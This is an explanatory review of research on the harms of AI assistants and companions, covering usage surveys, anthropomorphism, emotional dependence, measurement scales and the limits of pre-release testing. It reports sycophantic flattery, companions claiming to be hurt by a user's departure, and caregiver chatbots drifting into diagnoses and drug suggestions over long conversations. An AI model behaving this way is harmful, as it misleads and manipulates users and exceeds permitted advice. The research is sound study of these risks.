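# Research on human-AI interaction: assessing the harms of AI assistants and designing protections

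## What are AI assistants, and what research on them was called for?

Research on human-AI interaction studies what people come to believe about the AI systems they use, how much they rely on them, and how the systems change their habits and their dealings with other people. Much of this work now concerns AI assistants, which converse in ordinary language and carry out tasks for a user. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, is the best known. Some people talk to an assistant every day for months, and some become attached to it. In 2024 a large group of researchers, most of them at Google, argued that judging the harms of such relationships requires studying users over time as well as testing the software.

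*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines an assistant as an artificial agent that people direct in ordinary language. Its purpose is to work out the steps a task needs and carry them out for the user, in one or more areas, as the user would expect. In the paper's example, a user asks for a restaurant booking, and the assistant asks about cuisine and time, looks in the calendar for clashes, searches the web, checks the options with the user and fills in the restaurant's form. The definition is based on function rather than performance, so it includes the faulty assistants that people worry about, such as one that sends an email its user never wanted.

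An AI assistant replies in fluent sentences, and the user can argue with the reply, whereas a search engine returns a list of pages and leaves the reading, comparing and deciding to the user. Many assistants also remember earlier conversations, which lets them tailor advice and tone to one person. Increasingly, they also take actions for the user. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, an announcement of 2 December 2026, describes personal agents, called dots, that "learn what matters to you" and look for ways to help before the user asks. In one example, a dot finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

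An AI companion is a product that people build or use mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some users of Replika, a companion made by Luka, have formed romantic relationships with it. The boundary between companions and general-purpose assistants depends on use as much as on design. Gabriel and colleagues expect the same person to treat an assistant as a secretary at some times and as a confidant, tutor or coach at others. A study of attachment that left out general-purpose assistants would therefore miss much of the attachment people form to AI.

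### How many people use them, and for what

OpenAI says more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week and over 100 million of them pay, according to *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news brief from DoNews in early December 2026. In February the company had reported 900 million weekly users.

Two recent surveys show steep growth in the use of AI chatbots by US adults, but they give different figures for how many use them. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found that 65% of adults had used a large language model (the kind of software behind ChatGPT) in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. The Pew Research Center put the share of adults who use chatbots at 49%, up from 33% two years earlier, according to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society*. The weekly figure is the larger of the two, although weekly use should be less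 common than use overall, so wording or sampling must account for some of the gap.

Emotional use is also common, and much of it happens on general-purpose products. In a survey reported in Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026), 27% of American adults who use the internet had significant emotional or social interactions with systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. A third of that group, or about 9% of adult internet users, considered the system a friend. According to 김 (2026), in *사람보다 네가 더 좋아""…AI에게 속마음 털어놓는 시대*, half of the people who use chatbots this way said the conversations make them feel better when they are stressed or upset, and the habit was about equally common across race, sex and level of education. The same article describes a South Korean survey of 1,110 young job seekers, in which 31% said they turn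 first to a friend with a worry, 26% to generative AI and 18% to their family.

People are uneasy about AI assistants, and sometimes about their own use of them. Of the users Rainie and Anderson surveyed, 39% said they were growing overly dependent on these systems for answers, and 22% said they had felt manipulated. *Do Americans think chatbots hurt or help people using them for loneliness* (Yam, 2026) reports that more Americans think chatbots hurt people who seek social and mental health support from them than think they help. These findings record respondents' opinions and feelings at a single moment. Someone who feels better after a conversation may be lonelier three months later, and someone who worries about depending on an assistant may be doing well.

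Personal agents are newer, and the figures on their use are less certain. Meta launched its agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026. Muse "books, buys and negotiates" for the user (Constantin, 2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*) and is open only to people aged 18 and over (ABC News, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half (CNA, 2026, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*), but the number of accounts overstates use. Internal data that reporters saw some weeks after the launch showed a little over 3 million people giving Muse at least one prompt a week (The Information, *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that about a quarter of those who set it up use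 it daily (Сизов, 2026, *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*).

OpenAI released dots in September to subscribers on its Pro plan and in December to those on the cheaper Plus plan. In *Dots opens up*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz (2026) that the agents need a lot of computing power. He also said a limited release would help the company and its users learn how people use them, which means this learning starts after the product is on sale.

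### Anthropomorphism and sycophancy

Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities, such as feelings, to something that is not human. Some owners of the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that looks nothing like a person, clean the floor themselves so that the machine can rest. Gabriel and colleagues draw on psychological research that treats the habit as largely involuntary, because people know most about people and so reason from human cases when something behaves even slightly like a person. In experiments from the 1990s, participants were polite to computers even though they were fully aware that they were dealing with machines.

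Assistants offer far more humanlike cues than a vacuum cleaner does. Developers add some on purpose, such as a name, a voice, or a "typing" icon borrowed from messaging apps. Others come from the training data, because people wrote most of it. Gabriel and colleagues cite an analysis of dialogue collections commonly used for training, in which about a fifth of the dialogues contained statements that would be false if a machine made them, such as a claim to have cried at a film.

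Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. For example, if a user with two months' savings plans to quit their job and open a café, a sycophantic assistant might call the plan bold and inspiring. Gabriel and colleagues attribute the risk partly to developers, who may have a commercial incentive to make relationships with assistants "frictionless". They also expect sycophancy and human-likeness to compound each other. A feed that shows people only what they already believe is fairly unobtrusive, but a human-like assistant can deliver the same agreement more convincingly.

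### What the 2024 report asked for

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* appeared in April 2024 with 57 authors, most from Google DeepMind and Google Research and some from universities including Oxford and Edinburgh. Google makes AI assistants, so its researchers were describing a gap in their own industry's testing.

The authors sort evaluation into three layers: AI capabilities, human-AI interaction and broader systems. Testers examine what the system or its components produce at the first layer, the risk of harm to a person who uses it at the second, and effects on society, the economy and the environment at the third. For misinformation, they can count how often an assistant makes false statements, measure how often people believe them, or track how falsehoods spread as more people take up assistants. Good results at one layer do not guarantee good results at the next. An assistant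 that rarely makes false statements could still do badly at the second layer if the few it makes are very persuasive. The authors give model developers the main responsibility for testing capabilities, and product developers a special responsibility for testing interaction before release. They think public bodies and outside specialists are often better placed to study the wider effects.

When they surveyed existing evaluations, they found that most were at the capabilities layer. They called the shortfall an "evaluation gap" because developers were not measuring several important kinds of harm, which could go undetected. They found that adequate evaluations were limited or missing for manipulation and for whether a relationship with an assistant is appropriate, which they judge by values such as benefit, autonomy and care. The available test for anthropomorphism illustrates the problem.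 A tester can check whether a model claims to have preferences or a family history, but this doesn't show what a lonely person comes to believe after reading such claims every evening for months.

By 2024 there were studies of human-AI interaction, on topics such as trust and persuasion, but developers did not routinely run them on assistants. Such studies require time, human participants, skill in designing experiments and ethical review. As a practical step, the authors suggested expanding the role of user-testing teams, which most companies with consumer products already employ.

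Their first recommendation on human-assistant interaction is therefore that researchers and developers should prioritise human-computer interaction research, the study of how people use computers, to evaluate these harms. They proposed three topics for this research.

The authors called for longitudinal studies, which measure the same people more than once, to establish how human-like features affect users in the long run. Trust and attachment take time to form, so a single session can miss them. The authors also warned against relying on questionnaires alone, because people may depend too heavily on an assistant without noticing, and suggested observing how people make decisions.

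Research was also called for on how susceptibility differs between individuals and between groups. Lonely people might be more susceptible, since in one cited experiment, participants whom researchers had made more aware of their own loneliness saw a vaguely humanoid robot as markedly more human-like. Children and older people might also be more susceptible.

The last topic, the nature of user vulnerability, is partly conceptual. Vulnerability might be a trait that some people have, such as youth or isolation, or a position anyone is in when a company knows intimate things about them and controls a service they rely on. Gabriel and colleagues lean towards the second view in places, writing that "we are also all in a position of vulnerability" in relation to assistants, but they also recommend protections for vulnerable users in particular. Which view is right affects whether a safeguard should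 cover everyone or only some people.

The authors wanted the findings to "inform safeguards and policies", and they listed candidate safeguards ranging from age restrictions to warnings after prolonged use. Gabriel and Manzini (2024), in *The ethics of advanced AI assistants*, a short summary for the public, described the aim as better mitigations and responsible decisions. This means that developers weigh the benefit of a human-like feature against the likelihood and severity of harm before adding it, and that regulators have evidence to act on. The authors conceded that some of the wider social harms they described were hypothetical and could not, on their own, guide the development of AI, which is a fair reason to do the studies.

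### Statistical terms

One invented study can illustrate the statistics that such research uses. Suppose researchers want to know whether an assistant that talks like a friend makes people lonelier. They recruit 1,000 people and randomly choose who gets the friendly assistant. This is called random assignment, and a study that uses it is a randomised trial. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, apart from chance differences. If people chose for themselves, lonely people might pick the friendly assistant more often, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that it had made them lonely.

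The 500 people who do not get the friendly assistant are the control group. The trial isolates the effect of friendliness if they use a plainer assistant instead, but it measures the effect of having an assistant if they use none.

Preregistration means that researchers publish their hypotheses, measures and planned analysis before they see the data. This guards against selective reporting. By the usual standard, a measure has a 5% chance of showing an effect when there is none, so a team that tries 20 independent measures has about a 64% chance of at least one false positive. Without preregistration, the team could report that result and leave out the rest.

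Loneliness questionnaires use different scales, so researchers often express effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much scores vary between people. If the average score is 50 and the SD is 10, roughly two thirds of people score between 40 and 60, provided the scores follow a bell curve. An effect of 0.2 SD is then 2 points, which would move a person from the middle of the group to above about 58% of it. A change of that size could be important across a billion people even though it is hard to notice in any one of them.

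Differences between shares of people are measured in percentage points, by subtracting one percentage from the other. Weekly use in Rainie and Anderson's surveys rose from 52% to 65%, an increase of 13 percentage points, or 25% of the starting figure. News reports often confuse the two measures.

A confidence interval shows how far chance might have moved a result. Researchers usually give the 95% interval, which comes from a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. If the friendly group in the invented trial ends up 2 points lonelier, the interval runs from about 0.8 to 3.2 points, and chance alone is an unlikely explanation. If the difference is 1 point, the interval runs from about −0.2 to 2.2, which includes zero. The trial would then have shown neither an effect nor the absence of one, since a true increase of 2 points would also fit the data.

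## What counts as harm in a relationship with an assistant, and how can it be measured?

A trial can show that people become more attached to a friendly assistant than to a plain one. Deciding whether the extra attachment is bad for them also requires a judgment about what people should want from such a relationship. Researchers make this judgment even when they don't address it, because every questionnaire on the subject treats some feelings as symptoms and others as normal.

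### Four values and four risks

Later in 2024, six contributors to the report by Gabriel and colleagues set out a way of judging these relationships in *The Code That Binds Us* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues). The paper takes four values from what ethicists have written about what makes a relationship between people appropriate.

Benefit is the simplest criterion. If a relationship never does a person any good, or its burdens consistently outweigh its benefits, there is a presumption against it. Flourishing concerns whether, in the longer run, the relationship leaves people room to become who they want to be. Autonomy means acting on one's own motives. The paper borrows its test for autonomy from medical consent, which requires patients to be capable of deciding, free from control by others and adequately informed. Care is a commitment to meet another's needs. The paper assumes that an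 assistant feels no concern for anyone, so the commitment has to come from the company that makes it.

The authors treat these values as a minimum and leave each person to decide what kind of relationship with an assistant, if any, they want beyond that. They identify four risks of falling below the minimum, one for each value.

AI assistants can cause direct emotional or physical harm through disturbing replies and bad advice. In 2023 a New Zealand supermarket's AI meal planner recommended a drink that would have produced chlorine gas. A long relationship makes bad advice more dangerous because people are more likely to follow it when they regard the assistant as a trusted friend.

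Relationships with too little friction put personal development at risk. One Replika user liked that the companion came with no family or friends to deal with, saying, "I'm in control, and I can do what I want." Someone whose companion always agrees has little reason to ask where they went wrong, and may come to expect relationships with people to be as easy. Developers tend to build products like this because they rely on revealed preferences, which are what users click on or rate highly. Ideal preferences, which are what users would want if they were fully informed and had time to think, are much harder to collect.

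The risk to autonomy is that a user's emotional dependence will be exploited. Attachment to an assistant can be as harmless as a child's attachment to a toy. Manzini and colleagues use the term "emotional dependence" when parting with the technology becomes emotionally difficult or impossible, which leaves the user less able to make free and informed decisions. A company could then use the attachment to extract private data or steer the user's beliefs. Emotional dependence between people can also be unequal, but a friend who abuses someone's trust risks their anger or the loss of their respect, while an assistant doesn't face those losses.

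Material dependence arises when leaving an assistant would cause practical difficulties. In one of the paper's examples, a visually impaired person turns down a healthcare programme that would help them get around the city, because their assistant already does this and they expect it to keep working. If the developer then withdraws the product, the user has lost both. The paper treats such reliance as objectionable only when no commitment from the developer matches it. No questionnaire given to users can detect that mismatch, so a researcher would have to look at the company's notice periods, its plans for closing the service and its record. The paper's main example is Luka's withdrawal of some Replika features in early 2023, which caused emotional as well as practical loss.

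The paper acknowledges that it draws on Western philosophy and that reasoning from human relationships may mislead, since some people turn to an assistant because it is not a person. A harder problem in practice is that the paper does not rank the values, so it gives little help when a relationship satisfies one and violates another.

### Well-being, autonomy and choice

One way to settle such conflicts is to count only well-being, so that an assistant harms people if it makes them suffer more or enjoy life less. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) compares a person's life with what it would be in a world without the companion and in a world where someone had designed it more responsibly. The person is harmed if they are worse off than they would be in at least one of these worlds. By this definition, a companion that cheers up a lonely man can still harm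 him if it also discourages him from seeing friends and a better design would not have. Knox and colleagues add that merely failing to benefit someone is not a harm, which is hard to reconcile with the comparison to a better design. Still, the two comparisons correspond to the two kinds of control group a trial can use, people with no assistant and people with a different one, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same product.

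A second standard counts lost autonomy as a harm even when the user is content. Knox and colleagues list reduced autonomy separately from reduced emotional well-being, and define it as a diminished capacity to set and pursue one's own ends. Their example is a smoker who wants a cigarette now but also wants to quit. Giving them the cigarette satisfies the immediate desire but undermines the wish to quit, so their satisfaction in that moment is not evidence that the cigarette did no harm. An assistant that always keeps the conversation going may similarly undermine a user's wish to spend fewer evenings on it.

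Others would say that competent adults who understand what an assistant is are entitled to a close relationship with it, and that outsiders shouldn't call the relationship harmful just because they find it sad. The objection is that the product influences this choice. People see human qualities in an assistant largely involuntarily, and nobody accepting the terms of service can foresee how they will feel after a year.

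The three standards disagree about this invented case. A retired man talks to a companion app for three hours every evening. He knows it is software, understands how the company makes money, and says he would choose it again. His mood is better than before he installed it. But when the service failed for a weekend, he couldn't sleep, and when the company doubled the price, he paid at once because he couldn't imagine leaving.

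He is fine by the standard of well-being, at least compared with having no app, but he is harmed by the standard of autonomy, because he can no longer refuse what the company asks of him. If his own informed choice is what matters, nothing needs to be put right. Plenty of people find it unthinkable to leave a spouse, and nobody treats that as a symptom. A defender of the autonomy standard can reply that a spouse also has something to lose, whereas the company loses little by exploiting his attachment. That is a good reply, but it supports limiting what the company may do with his attachment more than discouraging the attachment.

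Judging by choice and judging by autonomy would lead to the same conclusion if the man stayed because he believed his companion would suffer. Knox and colleagues cite reports of companions that describe themselves as hurt by, or afraid of, a user's departure. If he believed such claims, he wouldn't be adequately informed, and his choice would no longer count for much. To inform people who hold different standards, a study therefore needs to record at least how users feel, whether they could stop, and whether they understand and endorse what they are doing. Averaging the three would be useless, because these people disagree about how much each should count.

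### What researchers can measure

Psychologists had questionnaires for much of this long before chatbots existed. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reviews scales for mood, social life, thinking and values, and argues that AI researchers should use them to measure an assistant's effects on people, treating it as an intervention. The table gives one instrument or method for each of the main quantities.

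| Quantity | Instrument or method | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Mood | WHO-5 Well-Being Index | How often people felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested over two weeks |
| Loneliness | UCLA Loneliness Scale | How often people feel left out or short of companionship |
| Human contact | Lubben Social Network Scale | How many relatives and friends people hear from, confide in and could call on |
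| Dependence | Affective Dependence Scale | How much people need the assistant and how they would take its loss |
| Reliance on advice | Share of suggestions followed | Whether people follow bad suggestions as readily as good ones |
| Skills | Test without the assistant | What people can do alone, compared with their own earlier results |
| Self-disclosure | Ratings of chat transcripts | How much private information people reveal |
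| Beliefs about the assistant | Mind perception scale | Whether people think it can feel, want and plan |

On the World Health Organization's WHO-5, people rate five positive statements from 0 to 5, and researchers multiply the total by four to get a score out of 100. Because the statements are all positive, a low score indicates a lack of good feeling rather than specific symptoms. To measure symptoms of depression, researchers often use the PHQ-8, which has eight questions about the past two weeks. A score of 10 or more indicates at least moderate symptoms.

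Loneliness is a feeling and isolation is a lack of contact, so a person can be lonely in a crowded house or content with one friend. An assistant could make people feel less lonely while they see less of their friends, and a study that measured only loneliness would show only the benefit. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured both for this reason in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*.

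Studies use different versions of the UCLA loneliness scale, which makes their results hard to compare. Fang and colleagues used eight of its questions, with answers from 1 to 4. *The Adaptation Paradox* (2025), a study of companion chatbots, used a short version with answers from 1 ("never") to 5 ("always"), so a 3 does not mean the same thing in both studies. In the Fang trial, participants' loneliness at the start averaged 2.22, with a standard deviation of 0.77, so an effect of 0.2 standard deviations would have moved the average by about 0.15 points.

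Some researchers combine several measures into one score. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed users of the companion service Character.AI twice, averaged the answers to six questions, one each on life satisfaction, positive feelings, negative feelings, loneliness, social support and belonging. Asking only one question per topic saves respondents' time, and the six answers were correlated strongly enough to justify a single score. However, that score cannot show whether a person became sadder or only lost touch with people. The survey also asked how many chatbots people feel at ease with when talking about private matters, a question adapted almost word for word from the Lubben question about relatives and friends.

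For practical advice, the line between reliance and overreliance is fairly clear: a person relies too much on an assistant when they accept a wrong answer. An experimenter can measure this by planting errors and counting how many the person accepts. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that emotional support has no equivalent, since nobody can say how much comfort from an AI is too much. The paper therefore defines emotional overreliance by its character, as reliance that becomes compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing. It defines relational harm separately, as what happens to the person as a result, because researchers couldn't study how often overreliance leads to harm if the definition of overreliance already included it.

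Questionnaires are weakest at measuring skills. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026), a programmer reported that their coding skills had begun to atrophy because they now spent more time reviewing code than writing it. The programmer may be right, or may have lost only confidence. Finding out which requires testing them without the assistant and comparing the result with an earlier one.

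Users' beliefs about an assistant may explain why one becomes dependent and another does not, though the beliefs are not harms in themselves. In *Measuring Machine Companionship*, Banks (2025) asked people whether their companion was capable of things such as desire and self-control. To measure closeness, she also had them choose among seven pairs of circles representing themselves and the companion, with each pair overlapping to a different degree. This measure comes from research on human couples and is quicker to answer than a page of questions.

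### Scales for bonds with AI

Older scales do not cover a partner that is always available and may lose its memory in a software update. Several teams have therefore written new ones. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2026) shows how this is done.

The team interviewed 52 people in China who had emotional ties to an AI, 35 of whom described it as a romantic partner. The interviewers asked, among other things, how they would feel if their entire chat history disappeared and the AI no longer remembered them. The researchers identified 48 themes in the transcripts and used them to write 51 statements. Three experts rated each statement for relevance and clarity, and the team dropped two. The researchers then surveyed 673 users and looked for statements that people tended to answer in the same way. They kept 20, in four groups of five: emotional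 realism (the sense that the connection is genuine), separation anxiety, emotional investment and romantic intimacy.

To check whether the scale measured a bond, the team tested its known-groups validity by comparing people whose bonds with their AI should differ in strength. On a range from 1 to 5, people who called their AI a tool or assistant averaged 2.23, those who called it a confidant averaged 3.59, and those who called it a friend, partner or family member averaged 4.17. The result is reassuring, but the test is not demanding, because people who call an AI their partner will naturally agree with statements about intimacy. A similar scale for love, in *Measuring Love Toward AI* (2026), passed this kind of test on five of its six kinds of love. The exception was practical love, where scores did not distinguish people who had had an AI lover from people who had not.

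A strong bond does not in itself count as harm on any of these scales. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.53 between bond scores and a measure of flourishing, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But the flourishing questions asked whether interacting with the AI gave people a sense of purpose or optimism, so anyone fond of their companion was likely to say yes. The correlation therefore shows that attached users credit the AI with doing them good, but not that their lives are going better.

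Banks defines and measures companionship as a connection that people value for its own sake and experience as positive. This is reasonable for studying companionship, but a miserable and compulsive attachment might score low on her scale, so a researcher looking for harm would need another measure as well.

### Measuring people as well as replies

AI companies mostly measure what their systems write. In *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, for example, OpenAI defined the behaviour it wanted in conversations such as those involving signs of psychosis or mania, and had mental health clinicians grade some of the replies. It estimated that replies fell short of the desired behaviour 65% to 80% less often than before. This estimate does not measure whether the people who received the replies fared better.

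A classifier can label a reply as manipulative, but manipulation succeeds only if the reader's decision changes, and the reply's text doesn't show whether it did. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this a gap in construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the concept it claims to measure. The problem is worse for harms that build up over many conversations, because each reply may be unobjectionable on its own.

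The framework starts with a hypothesis about how a feature of the model leads to a behaviour and how that behaviour affects the user. Researchers then vary the behaviour and measure its effect, which can appear in three places.

Psychological impact covers feelings, attitudes and beliefs, which researchers usually measure with questionnaires. If someone asked an assistant whether to leave a job, the Decision Regret Scale would be a good questionnaire to give them some months later.

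Behavioural impact covers what people do during and after an interaction with an assistant. During the interaction, researchers can measure how many questions people ask, how often they revise a draft and how long they pause between messages. Afterwards, researchers can check whether people follow the assistant's advice, such as by donating to a charity it recommended.

Output quality is the quality of what the person and the assistant produce together, such as the accuracy of a summary or success at a task. Measuring it separately from harm to the person helps researchers avoid the common mistake of assuming that better work means no harm was done. In the Milton study, some students said they got better grades when they handed schoolwork to a chatbot, and one said they learned less by doing so. A study that measured only the quality of the schoolwork would have recorded an improvement and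 missed any loss of learning.

The framework also allows for later tests without human participants. Once an experiment with people has shown that a pattern in the replies leads to a particular effect, testers can look for that pattern in new models' replies. The experiment has to come first, because without it nobody knows which patterns matter.

### From a concept to a score: emotional dependence

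Suppose a research team wants to know how many of an assistant's users are emotionally dependent on it. Manzini and colleagues define users as emotionally dependent if they find it emotionally very hard to part with the assistant and are less free to make decisions as a result.

The team needs statements that dependent people would agree with and others would not. It could borrow four from the Affective Dependence Scale, as adapted for chatbots and used by Milton and colleagues. In shortened form they are:

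1. I always need AI chatbots to be available.
2. I could not bear to lose access to them.
3. I need AI chatbots more than others.
4. I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots.

People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the score is the average. A user who answers 4, 2, 3 and 2 scores 2.75. She counts as dependent if the team sets the cutoff at 2.5, but not if it sets the cutoff at 3 because that is the neutral answer. The choice of cutoff therefore affects the share of users the team reports as dependent, and the team can't determine the right cutoff from the four answers.

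Researchers checked PHQ scores against clinical interviews, which gave them an independent reason to choose 10 as the cutoff. A dependence scale needs a similar check. Researchers might find out which scores distinguish people who have tried and failed to cut down, or people who kept using a product after it began to make them unhappy. Until someone has done this, reporting average scores is safer than reporting how many people are dependent.

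Construct validity can fail before anyone sets a threshold. The visually impaired user who relies on an assistant to get around will have good reason to agree strongly with statement 1, but this dependence is material. Statement 3 is ambiguous, because "more than others" could mean more than other people need chatbots or more than the respondent needs other people. No statement covers the second half of the definition, about freedom to decide. Answers to the four statements may still correlate closely, which researchers check with a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. A high correlation shows that the statements measure something in common, but not that they measure dependence.

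A scale can also fail by counting benefits as symptoms. The LLM-D12 scale has separate statements for dependence on an assistant in tasks and decisions and for dependence on it as a companion. According to *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026), the companion statements include "It helps me feel less alone when I need to talk to someone." People who depend on an assistant would agree with that, but so would people it has helped without making them dependent. A product that only relieved loneliness would therefore raise its users' dependence scores.

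Milton and colleagues show how much scores can differ from people's own accounts. They surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week, and 74 agreed that they were dependent on them. Those 74 users' median answers to the four statements above were 2.5, 1, 2 and 1. Someone who gave those answers would score about 1.6, well inside the range for disagreement. On every dependence scale in the survey, the self-described dependent users scored on average as not dependent.

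The paper concludes that existing scales do not match what young people mean by dependence. Respondents described using chatbots frequently in all kinds of situations and handing over learning, decisions and emotional work. Clinical scales, adapted from research on addiction, concentrate on distress and compulsion. That explanation is plausible, but part of the mismatch may come from asking about different kinds of dependence. Only five of the 74 respondents used chatbots for reasons related to companionship. A student who can't start an essay without ChatGPT may be right to say that she is dependent, but not emotionally dependent. This distinction does not easily explain why respondents also tended to disagree with the statement "I rely too much on AI chatbots". Perhaps they thought their dependence was worth it. A scale that equates dependence with excess would not count them as dependent,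 and whether it should depends on the standard of harm the researcher has adopted.

Extreme wording also leaves most people near the bottom of a scale. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, average emotional dependence after the first week was 1.45 on a scale that starts at 1. Scores this low have little room to fall, and a small rise in the average may come from large changes in a few people. A trial like this should report how many people's scores changed substantially, as well as the average change.

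### Questionnaires, behaviour and chat text

Loneliness is a feeling, so measuring it requires asking the person who feels it. Questionnaires are also cheap and allow comparison with decades of earlier research. But Gabriel and colleagues warned that people may not notice their own dependence, and those who do may not want to report it.

Observed behaviour avoids that problem. A researcher can see how often people open the app, whether they follow its advice, or whether they choose to say goodbye to it when a study ends. But behaviour needs interpretation, and time spent, the measure companies can collect most easily, is a poor one. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.27 between the strength of people's bonds and how long they reported talking to the AI each day, which means that differences in daily time account for about 7% of the differences in bond scores. The share of conversations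 that were emotional had a stronger correlation, at 0.44. Among the young adults surveyed by Milton and colleagues, session length did not distinguish those who felt dependent, but they used chatbots more often, typically several times a day rather than several times a week, and their use had grown more. Both studies relied on users' own estimates of their time, so logs might give somewhat different results.

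The newest approach is to infer a person's state from their conversations. If it worked, a company could track the well-being of millions of users without surveying them, and step in early. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 766 people who donated their ChatGPT histories and completed the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire. Of these, 195 scored 10 or more.

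People with more symptoms held 14.2% of their conversations between 11 at night and 5 in the morning, compared with 9.7% for the rest. They also disclosed more about themselves and sought support more often, in 11.3% of the conversations rated for this, compared with 5.3%. Another AI model rated support-seeking and disclosure, and the researchers describe its ratings as unvalidated.

The differences between groups could not be used to identify individuals. Given one person from each group, the best classifier ranked the person with more symptoms higher 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At its standard setting, it flagged 49% of the people with scores of 10 or more. Of everyone it flagged, 34% had such scores, compared with about 25% of people picked at random. Among 766 people, it would correctly flag about 95, wrongly flag about 185, and miss another 100. If a company sent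 a message of concern to everyone flagged, about two in three recipients would have scores below 10.

The test was somewhat unfair, because the PHQ-8 covers two weeks and the histories could go back much further. Text might predict mood better if researchers measured both in the same week. Mitchell and colleagues favour developing such methods, but still warn that scores inferred from text may not measure the intended concept, and that without proper validation such scores are at best weak approximations tied to one context.

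Text is more useful for measuring behaviour that occurs in the conversation itself. Nguyen and colleagues listed 14 behaviours relevant to emotional overreliance and had five people look for them in 114 conversations donated by Character.AI and Replika users. At least one behaviour appeared in 63.2% of the conversations but in only 9.8% of the users' messages, so someone reading a few messages at random would usually find none. Signs of relational harm appeared in 12 conversations (10.5%). Openly available language models could detect 12 of the 14 behaviours to a satisfactory standard, although this counts a behaviour as detected if at least one of the set-ups the team tried could find it.

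The gap between 63.2% and 10.5% suggests that these behaviours often occur without harm, and a company that treated each of them as an emergency would mostly interrupt people who are all right. But the true rate of harm could be higher than 10.5%. If a user stops calling her sister, the transcript shows it only if she mentions it. Also, among the 63 people whose donated files had usable dates, half had histories covering about two and a half hours or less, which is too little time for anyone to become isolated or to try to stop.

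## Why are these harms hard to assess before an assistant is released?

Researchers can measure loneliness, dependence or reliance on advice equally well before or after an assistant is released, but it is harder to get a useful answer before release. A company could overcome some of the obstacles with more money, more participants or a later launch. Other obstacles would remain, because the relevant facts don't exist until people have used the assistant in ordinary life.

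### Harm that no single reply shows

Most safety tests evaluate a single reply to a single prompt. Ibrahim and colleagues describe two ways such tests miss harm. One is that harm can be compositional, where each reply looks benign but the repeated pattern does damage. Suppose a woman tells an assistant every evening that she is too tired to see her friends, and it always replies that rest matters and she should be kind to herself. A tester who read any one of these replies would approve it, but after forty evenings the assistant has helped her lose touch with her friends.

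Harm can also appear only after several turns of conversation. *InvisibleBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI products that support caregivers, describes a typical case. Models begin with safe general information, such as how common stress is among caregivers. Around the tenth turn they drift into diagnosis ("this sounds like depression"), and by the fifteenth they suggest specific drugs to ask a doctor about. An Illinois law prohibits AI systems from giving diagnoses or treatment plans without human oversight, so a model could pass a test of its first reply and still break the law later in the conversation. The paper also describes models that stop reacting to signs of stress after a user repeats them often enough.

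The main obstacle to testing for emergent harm within one conversation is cost. Testers can hold longer conversations, using paid participants or simulated users, and read them to the end. They can only sample the possible conversations, since a user who might respond in three ways at each of ten turns could produce 59,049 of them. Compositional harm is harder to test for, because testers also need to know how many acceptable replies are too many. No single one of the forty replies to the tired woman is the mistake, and only studies that follow people over time can show how much of this reassurance is harmful.

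### Effects that take months

Mitchell and colleagues compare two users who each mention low mood ten times. A user who does so in a single session may only be curious about the subject, while one who does so over ten weekly sessions may have a lasting problem. The two records could contain about the same amount of text, so a tester who ignored the dates would see little difference. An assistant might also miss the difference, because language models have often reasoned poorly about elapsed time, even when given the dates.

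A developer can test part of this with little effort by inventing a dated history and checking whether the assistant takes the ten-week version more seriously. This test does not measure how those ten weeks affect the user. Engineers can imitate years of wear on a car door by opening and shutting it 100,000 times in a few weeks, but nobody knows how to speed up a user's relationship with an assistant. A week-long trial with a thousand people does not show what happens to one person over several years.

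The five controlled studies that Mitchell and colleagues describe lasted three to twelve weeks. Longer studies lose more participants, which can distort the result if the people who leave differ from those who stay. For example, if 80 of 100 users improve by 1 point on a well-being scale and 20 get worse by 10 points, the average change is a loss of 1.2 points. But if the 20 who got worse stop answering, the researchers will report an average gain of 1 point. Participants who know that researchers are logging their conversations may also talk to the assistant differently.

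A company could study effects that take months to appear by postponing a launch for a year to run a longer trial, although waiting is expensive when competitors are releasing products. But no realistic delay would be long enough to show how growing up with an assistant affects a child.

### No fixed use and no fixed product

Developers usually evaluate a product for its intended use, so they can miss harms that arise from other uses. Gabriel and colleagues give the example of people who become emotionally attached to an assistant designed for office tasks. A team testing such an assistant would check its summaries and calendar entries, and might see no reason to ask users about loneliness. They suggest that testers write out hypothetical uses step by step, starting with the riskiest, such as medical or legal advice.

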